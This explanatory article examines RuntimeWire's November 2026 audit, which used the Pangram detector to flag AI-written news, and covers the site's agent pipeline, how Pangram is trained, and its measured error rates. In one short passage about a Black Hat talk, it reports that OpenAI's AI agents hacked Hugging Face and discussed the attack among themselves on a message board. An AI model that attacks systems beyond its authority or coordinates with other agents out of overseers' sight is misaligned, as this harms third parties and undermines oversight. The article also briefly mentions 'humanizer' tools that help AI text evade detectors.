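# RuntimeWire's November 2026 audit of AI-written news articles

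## What did the audit find, and who carried it out?

On 26 November 2026, the technology news site RuntimeWire published an audit of AI-written text in the news under the byline RuntimeWire Research. Pangram, a commercial AI detector from Pangram Labs, flagged 144 of the 1,282 news articles in the audit (11.2%) as at least half AI-written. The totals and an outline of the report are free to read, but the full report is for paying subscribers. RuntimeWire is itself an AI newsroom, meaning that AI systems write most of its articles. One person, the entrepreneur Ryan Merket, runs it.

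An AI detector is software that estimates whether a text was written by a language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It compares the finished wording with patterns from earlier examples of human and machine prose, without access to drafts, notes or any record of who typed what. The detector Pangram is popular among journalists, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram dreams of a slop-free future*. Researchers use it too. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran it on about 186,000 articles from the online editions of some 1,500 newspapers.

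RuntimeWire flagged 144 articles because their AI share, the portion of text that Pangram attributes to a language model, was at least half. If a reporter had a chatbot draft a story's background paragraphs and Pangram attributed 40% of the text to a model, the story would not be flagged. The other 1,138 articles may therefore contain some AI text.

A flag is also not proof of authorship. The detector can be wrong, since it may flag a person's stiff, formulaic prose and miss a model's. Even a correct flag doesn't show how much work a person put into the article. One reporter might spend two days on interviews, type up her notes and ask a chatbot to turn them into 700 words, while someone else types one line into the same chatbot and publishes the result. Pangram could give both articles the same score, because the extra work isn't visible in the wording. The score also doesn't identify who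 supplied the machine-written sentences, which may have been the reporter named at the top, an editor, a freelancer or a company's publicist.

The audit found that Pangram attributed at least half of the text of 144 articles to a language model. The broader claim that one news article in nine is AI-written would require a known error rate and a sample that represents news in general, and the public totals provide neither.

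### What RuntimeWire has made public

According to the free text, the full report separately covers staff reporting, contributor content, paid content, public AI use and unresolved policy questions. Contributor content is articles by people outside the staff, such as guest columnists and freelancers. Paid content is material that a company or other client pays to have published.

These divisions are sensible because the single total of 144 combines cases that mean different things. If a site runs a client's machine-written advertisement as paid content, readers learn something about what the site will sell, but very little about how its reporters work. A flagged guest column raises the question of what the outlet asks of its contributors. A flagged staff report is probably what most readers have in mind when they hear that a newspaper "uses AI".

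It helps to notice that the divisions rest on different evidence from the flags. Pangram scores wording, and wording does not show whether the author drew a salary, volunteered a column or paid for the space. Somebody has to sort the articles by byline, by label or by asking the outlet, and that sorting can go wrong independently of the detector. How RuntimeWire did it is not in the free text. Neither are these:

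- The outlets. Articles from a handful of national newspapers and articles from hundreds of small websites would answer quite different questions. Without names, it is also impossible to tell whether RuntimeWire's competitors were in the sample, or whether RuntimeWire's own articles were.
- The dates of the articles. Chatbots and newsroom habits have both changed quickly, so a count of articles from one month need not hold for another.
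- The sampling method. A random draw from everything that a set of outlets published would support some inference to the rest of their output. A batch of articles that somebody already found suspicious would not, and a batch from whichever feeds were easiest to collect would be hard to interpret at all.
- The version of Pangram.
- The results by group, meaning how the 144 flagged articles divide among staff, contributors and paying clients.

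Another group that uses the same detector treats the version number as important. The University of Maryland's AI News Audit, the project behind the newspaper study, moved to Pangram 3.3 in June 2026. According to its *Updates* (2026), the team then rescored all of its recent news articles and opinion pieces, presumably to avoid mixing scores from two versions in one count. The team also put the data on Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share datasets and models, with a stable alias in place of each author's name. Outsiders can therefore download the articles' scores to check the Maryland figures, whereas for RuntimeWire's figure they have only two whole numbers and a percentage.

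Subscribers may well have some of these answers. Business publications often release the headline finding for free and charge for the details, and there is nothing improper in that. But it means the number has reached more people than can check it. The free text also names no outlet, so an editor cannot tell from it whether any of the 144 articles came from her site, and she has no specific flag to accept or dispute.

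### How RuntimeWire makes its articles

RuntimeWire covers startups, funding and AI. Merket, its founder and editor-in-chief, launched the site on 15 May 2026. He has spent two decades in technology startups and earlier built and ran his college's first online newspaper, according to *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents*, Kahn's 2026 feature for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism. Kahn cites a database of about 30 AI-native outlets like RuntimeWire worldwide.

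In *How I Built RuntimeWire*, published the month the site launched, Merket (2026) calls it the work of one person and a few thousand lines of code. He bets that one person with the right automation can publish more than a newsroom, but he does not claim that person can out-report one. Scoops that take fifteen phone calls "still belong to humans", he writes. He wanted to automate the round-the-clock job of noticing what has happened and packaging it for every channel, which for RuntimeWire includes articles, videos, a podcast and an email recap.

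The work runs in three steps, which Merket calls ingest, curate and publish.

The ingest step collects material from news feeds, web pages, lists of accounts on X, and Threads. Every 30 seconds, a program checks which of these sources are due for a visit. When it finds a post on X, it collects the author's full thread, up to about 50 posts, on the assumption that a single post rarely contains the whole story. Everything goes into a database table as raw candidates. A simple pattern-matching rule assigns each a provisional category, such as funding or a new product, which a later step can change.

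An AI "assignment editor" curates the stories, and Merket says he tuned this agent the hardest. (An agent here is a language model with a set task and some freedom in how to do it.) The system takes up to 25 candidates at a time and drops anything older than about 48 hours. A small, fast model, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini in the May 2026 setup, then classifies the rest, removes duplicates and scores each one as story or noise. News of a funding round should score differently from a rehash of yesterday's press release.

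In the last step, other agents acting as reporter and copy desk turn the approved candidates into articles. The system adds tags, an image or video, and links to the companies and people involved. The article then goes live immediately or is scheduled for a set time.

Two features of this design bear on the audit. Most of the editorial judgement happens in the middle step, which readers never see. The three steps, as Merket describes them, also don't require a person to read an article before it appears, though a person can step in and sometimes does.

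In an email to journalists that summer, Merket said the site had published 1,627 articles and drawn 205,000 article pageviews in its first eleven weeks. That is about 21 articles a day, with an average of some 126 views each, though Merket told WIRED that some stories get almost no traffic while the hits draw tens of thousands of readers. Ingram reports both totals in *A replay of the "are bloggers journalists?" debate but with AI* and adds that the site had published only 2.3% of 71,796 stories. Ingram takes these to be stories that the agents wrote, but Merket's account of the pipeline makes it likelier that most were candidates that the system collected and rejected. That would be less remarkable, since every newsroom ignores most of what reaches it. Merket put the running cost at about $100 a day, or roughly five dollars an article at 21 articles a day. He also said he had managed the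 site by text message from a camping trip in Big Bend National Park, in a week when it published more than 80 articles.

### The Black Hat scoop

RuntimeWire became widely known in August 2026 for its story about a surprise OpenAI talk at Black Hat, a computer security conference in Las Vegas. OpenAI discussed an incident in which its own AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, and disclosed for the first time that the agents had talked about the attack among themselves on a message board. Reporters in the room hurried to write it up, but RuntimeWire, which had nobody there, published first, more than three hours before WIRED.

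Merket told the reporter for Gizmodo's *An AI-Powered News Site Scooped Human Journalists. Now What?* that while scrolling through X he saw a photo from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, showing a QR code that led to the conference's live captions. He captured the transcript and gave it to his agents while the talk was still going on. They checked it against the speaker list, official materials and existing records of the incident, then drafted, edited and fact-checked an article. The first version went up about six minutes after he submitted the transcript. Merket told Kahn that he himself had decided the disclosure was news, and that the system holds a story back when the evidence is thin or it cannot attribute a central fact.

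The episode fits what Merket had written in May better than the word "scoop" suggests. A person noticed the photo and judged that it mattered, and OpenAI had volunteered the information in front of an audience. The agents sped up the work between the public statement and the finished article, which was the part of the job Merket had said he could automate.

WIRED took its defeat with some humour and unease. The web address of its article contains "haha I'm in danger", a joke from *The Simpsons*. *When an AI news site breaks a story* (Roush, 2026) reproduces a passage in which the article's writer, Kate Knibbs, pointed out that RuntimeWire "didn't have any writers at all". Knibbs also spoke to Nicholas Diakopoulos, who runs the Computational Journalism Lab at Northwestern University. He was not sure that AI-written news sites have much of an audience.

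Ingram, who has covered technology for many years, was more impressed. He found the article clear, comprehensive and better than much human technology writing, and wrote that he could not have told that AI agents had produced it. They produced its 1,500 words in six minutes, and he doubted that the fastest reporters he has known could have written even a paragraph in that time. He disagreed outright with Diakopoulos's point, arguing that a site that can publish market-moving news that quickly will find readers whatever journalists think of it. The dispute reminded him of the early 2000s, when conference panels argued over whether bloggers were journalists. His answer was much the same as it had been then, that anyone can do journalism and what matters is whether they care about the facts. He described his feelings as mixed. He worried about reporters at the start of their careers, whose first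 jobs he expects AI to take, and about people who will copy Merket's method with worse motives.

The Gizmodo writer read the same article and found it "rather flat and mechanical", a play-by-play without insight.

Two professionals disagreed about whether one piece of text read like a machine's work, even though both knew beforehand that it was. Such disagreements are much of the reason people who want to count AI-written articles use a detector rather than rely on readers' impressions. Whether Pangram is a good detector is a separate question, which has to be answered by testing it on texts of known origin.

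### How much a person checks

RuntimeWire's accounts of the human role are not entirely consistent. In his email to journalists, Merket described "a human editor making the final call". According to the site's ethics page, as quoted by Gizmodo, the pipeline starts and ends with people. In his May post, however, Merket said that he had automated himself out of as much of the work as he could. He also told Kahn that his editorial responsibility included "deciding what can be published automatically", which implies that some articles are published without anyone making a final call.

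RuntimeWire reports that it published 1,475 articles between 29 September and 28 October 2026. Of these, 68.4% had no automatic-publication timestamp, which the system adds when it publishes an article by itself. A matching user-account event, meaning a logged action from someone's account that corresponds to the article, existed for 41.2%. RuntimeWire cautions that neither figure proves that a human reviewed any of the articles.

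The caveat is right. About 1,009 articles lacked the automatic timestamp, and about 608 had a user event. Even if all 608 were among the 1,009, some 400 articles, or 27% of the month's output, had neither mark, so the two measures don't show how those articles were published. For the 608, the logged action might be a careful edit or one click on a button.

The month's output averaged about 49 articles a day, more than double the rate of the first eleven weeks. One editor could spend five minutes on each by working about four hours a day, including weekends, but that would leave little time to check sources.

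RuntimeWire has the best available evidence about its own articles because it owns the system and holds the logs, but it still cannot show from these two measures who read what. Pangram has only the published words of other people's articles. If timestamps and account records do not establish human review at RuntimeWire, a score based on wording can hardly establish its absence elsewhere.

Bylines don't reliably show who wrote an article either. RuntimeWire's articles carry Merket's name because, as he told Kahn, he is the one who answers for every story. That is a defensible use of a byline, but it leaves open who, or what, wrote the text. An auditor who uses bylines to separate staff articles from outside work will face the same ambiguity at any outlet whose editors think as Merket does. The audit itself is credited to "RuntimeWire Research" instead of a person, so its byline doesn't show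 whether Merket, his agents or someone else selected the articles and ran the test.

### RuntimeWire's stake in the result

RuntimeWire benefits if people come to see AI writing as normal. Its whole product is AI-written news, and part of the resistance to it comes from the feeling that proper news outlets do not work this way. A finding that about one article in nine from other sources is mostly machine-written weakens that feeling. A striking number in the free part of the report also helps sell subscriptions to the rest, whether it shows a lot of AI writing or very little.

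None of this implies that anyone manipulated the count. RuntimeWire used another company's detector, and 144 out of 1,282 is 11.2%. If the interest had any effect, it was more likely on choices made before or after the scoring: which outlets to include, whether to count paid content in the headline total, and where to set the cut-off. A cut-off at half is reasonable, but so are others, and a different one could have changed the headline figure. The free text gives the least detail about these choices.

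However, Merket knows from experience how such articles are produced. He has built a system that turns posts and press releases into news copy, and he has had to decide what can and cannot be concluded from a log entry. The warning attached to RuntimeWire's own figures is more candid than it needed to be. Ingram also noticed that Merket seemed as willing to publicise the site's misses as its successes, and admired this. The audit's outline separates staff work from contributed and paid material, which suggests that whoever designed it understands that "AI-written" covers several quite different situations.

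However, neither RuntimeWire's knowledge of the subject nor its motive shows whether its sample was representative or its count correct. The Maryland newspaper study also has a conflict of interest, since Max Spero, who co-wrote it, co-founded Pangram, which benefits when researchers rely on its detector. But readers can inspect that study's data, so they do not have to decide how much the conflict influenced anyone. Readers without a RuntimeWire subscription have to take the audit's selection of articles on trust.

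## How does Pangram decide that a text is AI-written?

Pangram is a neural network, so its behaviour comes from examples instead of rules that an engineer wrote, such as a list of suspicious words. During training, engineers at Pangram Labs gave it texts whose origin they knew, and an algorithm adjusted the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. The trained network then calculates a score between 0 and 1 for a new text from its words. A score near 0 means the text resembles the human examples, and a score near 1 means it resembles the machine-written ones.

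A count like RuntimeWire's also requires software to combine the scores for several parts of an article and somebody to choose a cut-off.

### Learning from pairs of texts

Pangram's founders described their early training method in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024). They started with about 28 million human-written documents, including 500,000 news articles. They used nothing written after 2021, so the documents could include very little machine-written text, since ChatGPT only appeared in late 2022.

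Collecting the machine-written articles took more thought, because a chatbot asked for a few hundred thousand articles will favour certain subjects and lengths if left to choose. If the human articles were mostly about court cases and the chatbot's were mostly about healthy habits, a network could separate them well by learning to recognise court cases. It would then mistake a chatbot's story about a trial for human writing.

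Emi and Spero therefore had a language model write a "synthetic mirror" of each human text, on the same topic and at about the same length. For a review, the prompt gave the name of the business, the star rating and the word count. For an essay, the model first suggested a title for the original, then wrote a new essay under that title. Some prompts also included the original's opening sentences, so that the model would continue in a similar style and the pair would be harder to tell apart. The founders also removed giveaway phrases such as "Sure, here is an essay about", because the network would otherwise have learned to look for those and little else. Because topic and length are matched, the main difference left for the network to learn is how the text is written.

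This worked, but accuracy stopped improving at around 40,000 examples for each type of text, and even a million examples in total didn't raise it above 98%. Most of the pairs were too easy. Once the network could separate a typical review from a typical imitation, another thousand typical reviews barely improved it.

The founders' solution was to go looking for the network's mistakes:

1. Train a first version on 360,000 examples.
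2. Run it over the large pool of human documents. Since people wrote all of them, every "AI" verdict is a false positive.
3. Pick up to 10,000 of these errors from each type of text and have a language model write a mirror of each one.
4. Add the misjudged texts and their mirrors to the training set, then train again.
5. Repeat until the new version is no better than the last.

In the third step, the mirrors help keep the network from treating a whole type of writing as human. Suppose it keeps misclassifying company earnings reports, which are stiff and repetitive whoever writes them. If the engineers added only the human reports, the network might learn to label all earnings reports as human. With a machine-written report beside each one, it has to find some other difference between human and machine writing.

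On news articles that the founders had kept out of training, this procedure cut the false positive rate from 0.55% to 0.001%. Outside tests may give different figures. The procedure searches for human texts that the network classified as AI, but not for AI texts that it classified as human, so it mainly makes the detector less likely to flag a text as AI.

### Why Pangram does not measure predictability

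Many earlier detectors relied on a simpler measure called perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Language models write by estimating which word is likely to come next, so a text written by one model should be fairly predictable to another. The original version of GPTZero, a rival commercial detector, combined perplexity with "burstiness", which is how much the predictability varies within a text. DetectGPT, an academic method, made small changes to a text and judged it to be probably machine-written if the original wording was much more likely than the altered versions.

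But a text can be predictable for other reasons. Emi and Spero give the example of the Declaration of Independence, which appears so often in training data that language models can predict almost every word. A perplexity detector will therefore tend to call it AI-written. News agency copy, which hundreds of sites reprint word for word, seems vulnerable to the same error. Simple English can also be predictable, which may be why several early detectors wrongly flagged so many essays by non-native speakers. The method also becomes less accurate as models improve. The founders found that both commercial rivals in their tests did badly on text from GPT-4, then the most capable model, and they blamed the limits of probability-based detection.

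A trained classifier like Pangram does not rely on machine prose being predictable, but it can do poorly on kinds of text that were missing from its training, and new language models keep producing new kinds. In May 2026 Pangram released version 3.3 after some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models had been passing as human.

It is also hard to say why the network gave a particular score. Perplexity at least has a definition that an editor can explain. In *Pangram Space*, Masrour (2026), an engineer at the company, concedes that networks like Pangram are often "black boxes". The company has begun researching what happens inside its own network. For now, an editor who disputes a flag can learn which passages scored high, but she can't get an explanation that she could check against the reporter's notes.

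### From chunks to a label

Pangram usually scores a news article in pieces. According to *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026), a study that ran the detector on financial analysts' reports, the software moved a window along each document of more than 400 words and estimated the probability that AI had written each segment. It then combined the results into a verdict on the whole document. Different Pangram documents call these pieces windows, segments or chunks.

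Where Pangram splits a document can affect the result. If a reporter's last paragraph and a chatbot's first one fall in the same chunk, the network gives the mixture a single score. On 15 May 2026 Pangram (2026) replaced version 3.3 with 3.3.1, which used the same network and changed only how the software segments documents of more than 450 words. Many news articles are longer than that, so some of them could have received different results from the two versions.

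The software then returns several numbers and a label for each article. AI News Audit's *AI Detection Metrics Explained* defines the ones the Maryland team publishes. The table applies them to an invented 800-word article, cut into four 200-word chunks. A reporter wrote the first half and a chatbot wrote the second, and the chunks score 3%, 5%, 97% and 99%.

| Metric | Meaning | Invented article |
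|---|---|---|
| AI likelihood | Overall probability that the article contains AI-generated text | Probably high, but the definition gives no formula |
| Max AI likelihood | Highest score of any chunk | 99% |
| Average AI likelihood | Mean of the chunk scores | 51% |
| AI delta | Maximum minus average | 48 points |
| AI content fraction | Estimated percentage of the text that AI wrote (the AI share) | 50% |

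The maximum helps find a single machine-written paragraph in an otherwise human article. The delta helps separate articles that have similar averages for different reasons. If all four chunks of an article score 51%, the average is also 51% and the delta is zero, which suggests that the classification was uncertain throughout rather than confident for each half.

The label for a whole article is cruder. Russell and colleagues used Pangram 2.0 for their newspaper study, in which an article was "mixed" if some segments were classified as human and others as AI. The researchers merged the detector's finer grades, counting "Unlikely AI" as "Human" and "Highly Likely AI" as "AI". They caution that a mixed label doesn't show what the AI did for the author.

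Pangram can also label an article "Mixed" when most of it is machine-written. Its *Inference API*, the documentation for programmers who send texts to the detector, includes a sample result labeled "Mixed" in which 70% of the text is AI-written, 20% AI-assisted and 10% human. This is consistent with Semafor's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026), which counted a guest column as AI only if it reached at least 80% on Pangram.

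The invented article, with its AI share of exactly 50%, fares differently under each way of counting:

- If the auditor counts any AI text, it is in. It would be in with a single AI chunk, too.
- If the auditor counts articles that are at least half AI, it is in, but only just. Had the reporter added one 20-word sentence to her half, the AI share would have been 400 words out of 820, or 48.8%, and the article would have dropped out.
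- Under the 80% rule it is out. With four equal chunks, an article needs all four to score as AI, since three make only 75%.

Other researchers have used different thresholds. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) calculates the share of each book's chunks that Pangram labels as anything except human-written. A book has "substantial" AI text if that share is more than 25%, and "light" AI text if it is above zero but no more than 25%. The invented article would be well into the substantial group.

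None of these cut-offs comes from the network. Lowering a cut-off catches more AI writing but also flags more human writing as AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that Pangram's false positive rate was very low for the "AI" label but much higher when the "mixed" label also counted as AI.

### When a person writes and AI edits

In the invented article, a person wrote one half and a chatbot wrote the other. Real articles often can't be divided this way. A reporter may write all 800 words and then ask a chatbot to tighten them. Nearly every sentence then contains her facts in partly new wording, so it makes little sense to ask which words are hers.

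Older versions of Pangram handled such texts badly because they were built to choose between human and AI, and nearly always gave a score close to 0 or 1. In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how much AI had edited a text instead. Three of the four authors work or worked at Pangram Labs, and the company has used the method since version 3.0, released in late 2025.

The training again started with texts written by people, this time news articles, reviews, short fiction and educational web pages. Three language models edited them according to 303 instructions, which ranged from "Fix any mistakes" to "Make it more descriptive". The researchers could then measure how far each edited text was from its original. In one method, a separate program converts each text into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning and style. The cosine distance between the two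 lists is 0 if the texts are identical and grows as they diverge. The other method counts how many phrases in the edited version have a close match in the original.

To check these measurements against human judgement, the researchers showed three experienced readers 100 pairs of edited texts and asked which text in each pair AI had changed more. Agreement was moderate, at about 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

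The network then learned to predict the distance from the edited text alone, since nobody who uses a detector has the author's first draft. In the paper's notation, the ideal score for a finished text *y* is E[Δ(*X*, *y*) | *Y* = *y*], where *X* is the unknown original and Δ is how much the AI changed it. This is the average amount of change over all the drafts that might have ended up as this text, so a person who arrives at the same wording without help gets the same score.

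Pangram's clues seem to include some words familiar from AI writing. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found "notably" about 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" about 21 times as often.

Pangram illustrates the scores with a human-written paragraph about the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro, which ChatGPT edited in three ways. An edit to clean it up for a literary journal scored 0.52, which version 3.0 labelled "lightly edited". An edit to make the language more vibrant scored 0.79, or "moderately edited". A rewrite in Ishiguro's style scored 0.89 and was labelled "fully AI", although the argument was still the human author's.

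The first of these results has an EditLens score of 0.52, but its label describes a light edit of a person's work. The score doesn't mean that AI wrote 52% of the words, which is important when reading RuntimeWire's figure.

The cutoffs between labels also depend on the model version. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint* puts the cutoff between edited and AI-generated text at 0.63 for an openly available EditLens model. A score of 0.79 would count as AI-generated under that cutoff, though scores from different models aren't strictly comparable.

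Translated text is particularly hard to classify. When Pangram Labs scored peer reviews for ICLR, a large AI conference, one reviewer had written five reviews in Chinese and translated them into English with GPT. Pangram rated one as lightly edited, two as moderately edited and two as heavily edited, which did not surprise the reviewer. Another reviewer, who had used a language model only to smooth the English, reported that every review was rated fully human. A newspaper that uses a model to translate its own reporters' work could get a similar range of ratings.

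### What "at least half" could mean

The audit's free text doesn't say which Pangram output RuntimeWire used for "at least half AI-written", and "half" could apply to more than one of the numbers Pangram returns. The natural reading is that the AI share was 50% or more.

The result also depends on the version of Pangram used. Pangram Labs released 3.1 in January 2026, 3.2 in February, 3.3 in May and Pangram 4 on 29 July. Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues (2026) report in *Pangram 4 Technical Report* that Pangram 4 is better than earlier versions at finding where human text gives way to AI text, and at detecting AI help scattered through a document. The Decoder (2026) reported that Pangram 3 would remain available only until 30 September. If RuntimeWire scored its articles in October or November, it presumably used Pangram 4 or the later 4.1. If it scored them in the summer, it may have used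 an earlier version. Epoch AI, a research group that has tested several detectors, fixed the versions for its own test because makers can update their detectors without notice.

Pangram 4 gives each chunk an "assistance score", and eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*, on a software company's blog, quotes the formula from the model card:

assistance score = P(AI-generated) + 0.5 × P(AI-assisted)

P is the probability that the network assigns to each category. A score of 0.5 can come from different sets of probabilities. The network may assign a probability of 1 to "a person wrote the text and AI edited it", which gives 0 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.5 each to "AI wrote all of this" and "a person wrote all of this", which gives 0.5 + 0. According to the model card, the score is not the probability of the displayed label. *SnapJudge* (2026), a study of detectors for mathematical writing, reports Pangram 4's results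 separately by its labels and by a cut-off that the researchers set on the score.

If a reporter writes an article herself and has a chatbot polish every paragraph, the network might give each chunk an 80% probability of being AI-assisted and a 20% probability of being AI-generated. The score would then be 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.6. The article would be among the 144 that RuntimeWire flagged if the cutoff was a score of 0.5 or more. It would also be flagged if RuntimeWire added the AI-written and AI-assisted shares of the text, which would total 100%. It would not be flagged if RuntimeWire used only the AI-written share, which would be zero because every chunk would be labelled "AI-assisted".

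An article can also pass the test on AI share but fail a cut-off on its average chunk score. If the machine-written chunks in the earlier example scored 90% and 92% instead of 97% and 99%, both would still count as AI, so the AI share would remain 50% and the article would pass the test of at least half. But the average chunk score would fall to 47.5%, and a cut-off on the average would exclude the article.

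These measures all give the same result for an article plainly written entirely by a person or entirely by AI, and most of the 144 may be like that. The measures differ on articles that people wrote and AI then reworked. Such articles are unlikely to be rare, since an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, which Thai and colleagues cite, found that about two-thirds of writing requests were to modify text the user had supplied.

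## How often is Pangram wrong?

Pangram rarely flags text that a person wrote without AI. The published false positive rates for news (the share of human-written articles it wrongly flags) range from one in 100,000 to one in 1,250. The false negative rate (the share of AI-written texts it misses) varies far more. Testers have found that it missed no plain chatbot prose, but also that it missed two-thirds of the texts from a model that had just come out. When AI has only edited a person's writing, people disagree about which result is correct.

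### The published false positive rates

*All About False Positives in AI Detectors*, by Pangram co-founder Emi (2025), gives the lowest false positive rate for news, 0.001%, and a rate of about 0.01% for writing overall. A Pangram spokesperson gave the same 0.01% to Semafor's Ruberry (2026) for *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram*. University of Chicago researchers Jabarian and Imas (2025) measured 0.08% on news in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*.

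For newer versions, the company also reports rates on news of 0.07% for Pangram 3.1 (Emi, Thai and colleagues, *Pangram 3.1*, 2026) and 0.03% for Pangram 3.3 (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, *Pangram 3.3*, 2026). For Pangram 4, Glickenhaus and colleagues report 0.0041% on what eesel AI describes as a million samples of English web text.

| Source | Date | Human-written test texts | False positive rate | One error in | Independent of the company? |
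|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emi | March 2025 | News articles | 0.001% | 100,000 | No |
| Spokesperson, in Ruberry | September 2026 | General figure | 0.01% | 10,000 | No |
| Jabarian and Imas | August 2025 | 300 news articles | 0.08% | 1,250 | Yes |
| Emi and colleagues | January 2026 | 100,119 news articles | 0.07% | 1,430 | No |
| Masrour and colleagues | May 2026 | 100,199 news articles in several languages | 0.03% | 3,300 | No |
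| Glickenhaus and colleagues | July 2026 | 1,000,000 English web texts | 0.0041% | 24,000 | No |

The largest gap in the table, between 0.001% and 0.08%, may be due to a single article. Jabarian and Imas had 300 human news articles and seem to have counted each one four times, once for each language model in their study. One flag in 1,200 scorings would be 0.08%. A sample of 300 is also too small to distinguish such low rates. If Pangram wrongly flagged one human article in 1,000, a test on 300 articles would find no errors about three times in four.

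Pangram's error rate also depends on the cut-off, the score above which a passage counts as machine-written. For each type of text, Jabarian and Imas chose the cut-off that best separated their human passages from their machine-written ones. For news, it was only about 0.24. With a cut-off of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of their 1,992 human passages.

The company's own figures are harder to reconcile. In its tests, Pangram 3.1, as of January 2026, falsely flagged news articles at 70 times the rate that Emi had published ten months earlier. The test articles may have changed along with the detector. Pangram 3 also introduced labels for AI-edited text, so it could mislabel a human article in more ways. Applying the earlier 0.001% rate to an audit from late 2026 would be a mistake. The Pangram 4 figure is more recent, but it covers general web text rather than news.

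A false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that a detector flags. In *Scanning for Pangram errors*, the owner of a small romance book community, veryfineprint, misreads "1 in 10,000" as the chance that a flagged text is human-written. That chance also depends on how many of the scanned texts are human-written. If someone scanned a newspaper archive from 1995, every flag would be wrong, however low the false positive rate.

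### The University of Chicago study

Jabarian and Imas also compared Pangram with its competitors. They took passages people wrote before 2020: 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 100 restaurant reviews, 192 résumés and 1,000 excerpts from novels. Four language models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote a counterpart to every passage, on the same topic and of similar length. The human news articles averaged 460 words, the novel excerpts 967 and the Amazon reviews 80.

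The researchers ran all of it through three commercial detectors and a free one built on RoBERTa, an older language model. They then repeated the test after putting the machine-written passages through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites AI text to look human. They declared no conflicts of interest. The table gives their results for news, with a range where the result depended on which model wrote the text.

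| Detector | Human articles flagged | AI articles missed | AI articles missed after StealthGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.08% | 0–0.3% | 1.3–3.7% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.3% | 0–1.0% | 4.4–7.4% |
| GPTZero | 1.0% | 0–1.7% | 35–57% |
| RoBERTa | 78% | 6–14% | 57–95% |

Pangram was also fairly accurate on passages of under 50 words. It flagged none of the short human news passages, and its highest false positive rate was 2.5%, on restaurant reviews. It missed 22% of the short news passages by Claude Opus 4 and 11% of those by Gemini, but the percentages imply that there were only nine passages from each model, so it missed three in total.

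These are close to best-case results, because the researchers tuned each detector's cut-off on the same passages they used to test it. With a fixed cut-off of 0.5 for every type of text, Pangram missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI passages, depending on the model. The AI texts were also simple, because each model followed a single prompt and nobody edited the result. Most newsrooms are unlikely to use a chatbot this way.

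### Tests on newer models

Jabarian and Imas expected their results to become outdated because language models and detectors both keep changing, and this happened in spring 2026. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) tested Pangram on 100 scientific abstracts from 2010 and on counterparts to each written by language models. Shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March, Pangram 3.2 classified 66% of that model's abstracts as fully human, although nobody had tried to disguise them. It classified every human abstract correctly. Version 3.3.2, from May, did much better, presumably because Pangram Labs had added text from the new model to its training data.

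Pangram's training method favours missing AI text over flagging human text. Emi says the company searches for false positives and penalises the detector much more heavily for misjudging a human text than an AI one. An audit that includes articles from the weeks after a popular model's release could therefore undercount AI writing.

Epoch AI tested Pangram 3.3.2 in June 2026 on blog posts, fiction and scientific writing, in passages of about 500 words. Pangram flagged none of the 495 human passages as AI-written, and it caught all 297 passages that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from a basic prompt, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog. The testers also showed each model five real passages by an author and asked for a new one in the same style. Pangram missed 30 of these 297 imitations, or 10%.

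Pangram missed 1% of the imitations in fiction, 4% in blogging and 25% in science, including nearly half of the scientific passages by Gemini. Epoch AI counted a "Mixed" label as a miss, and without that rule the overall miss rate falls from 10% to 6%. The test included no news, but an outlet could easily give a chatbot five of a columnist's old pieces and ask for a sixth, with no intention of fooling a detector.

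Several other groups tested Pangram on human texts in 2026:

- For *Synthetic Sources* (2026), researchers drew 200 human texts at random from RAID, a public benchmark that includes news articles. Pangram flagged none. It also caught all the texts that the researchers generated with recent models.
- Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, and it flagged two.
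- Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, ran Pangram 4.1 on 9,687 English texts from public datasets of news, fiction, student essays and other writing. It flagged none. Emi is one of the paper's authors, so this test is not fully independent.

Including Epoch AI's passages, the tests produced two false flags in about 30,500 texts, or roughly one in 15,000. That is in the same range as the company's 0.01%, though it isn't a proper estimate of the rate, because the tests used different versions and their texts may overlap. The company's figure for misses seems less reliable. Glickenhaus and colleagues report that Pangram 4 misses 0.34% of AI texts, but version 4.1 missed about 3% in the test by Desai and colleagues.

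Pangram might do better on old texts than on new articles, even when an outsider chooses the texts. Anything that has been on the public web for years could be in Pangram's training data with the label "human". The company says it keeps its own test texts out of training, but an outsider usually can't check whether the texts she chose were also kept out.

### Second-language writers and other languages

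Early detectors did poorly on writing by non-native English speakers, and the evidence on Pangram is encouraging but thin. Masrour and colleagues report that version 3.3 flagged none of 91 essays by non-native speakers that were used in a 2023 study of detector bias. With so few essays, Pangram could still wrongly flag about 3% of such writing. The essays have also been public for years, and the company cautions that developers can easily train on public benchmarks.

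A blogger called Cremieux ran a test closer to journalism, after an article in the *Pan African Review* argued that detectors are biased against African writers because those writers have learned to write careful, grammatical English. If so, Pangram should flag articles the publication ran before chatbots were common. Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, reports that Pangram flagged none of 150 articles from before 2024. That is good evidence against a large bias, but it can't rule out a false positive rate of 1% or 2%, which would be many times the rate for English prose in general.

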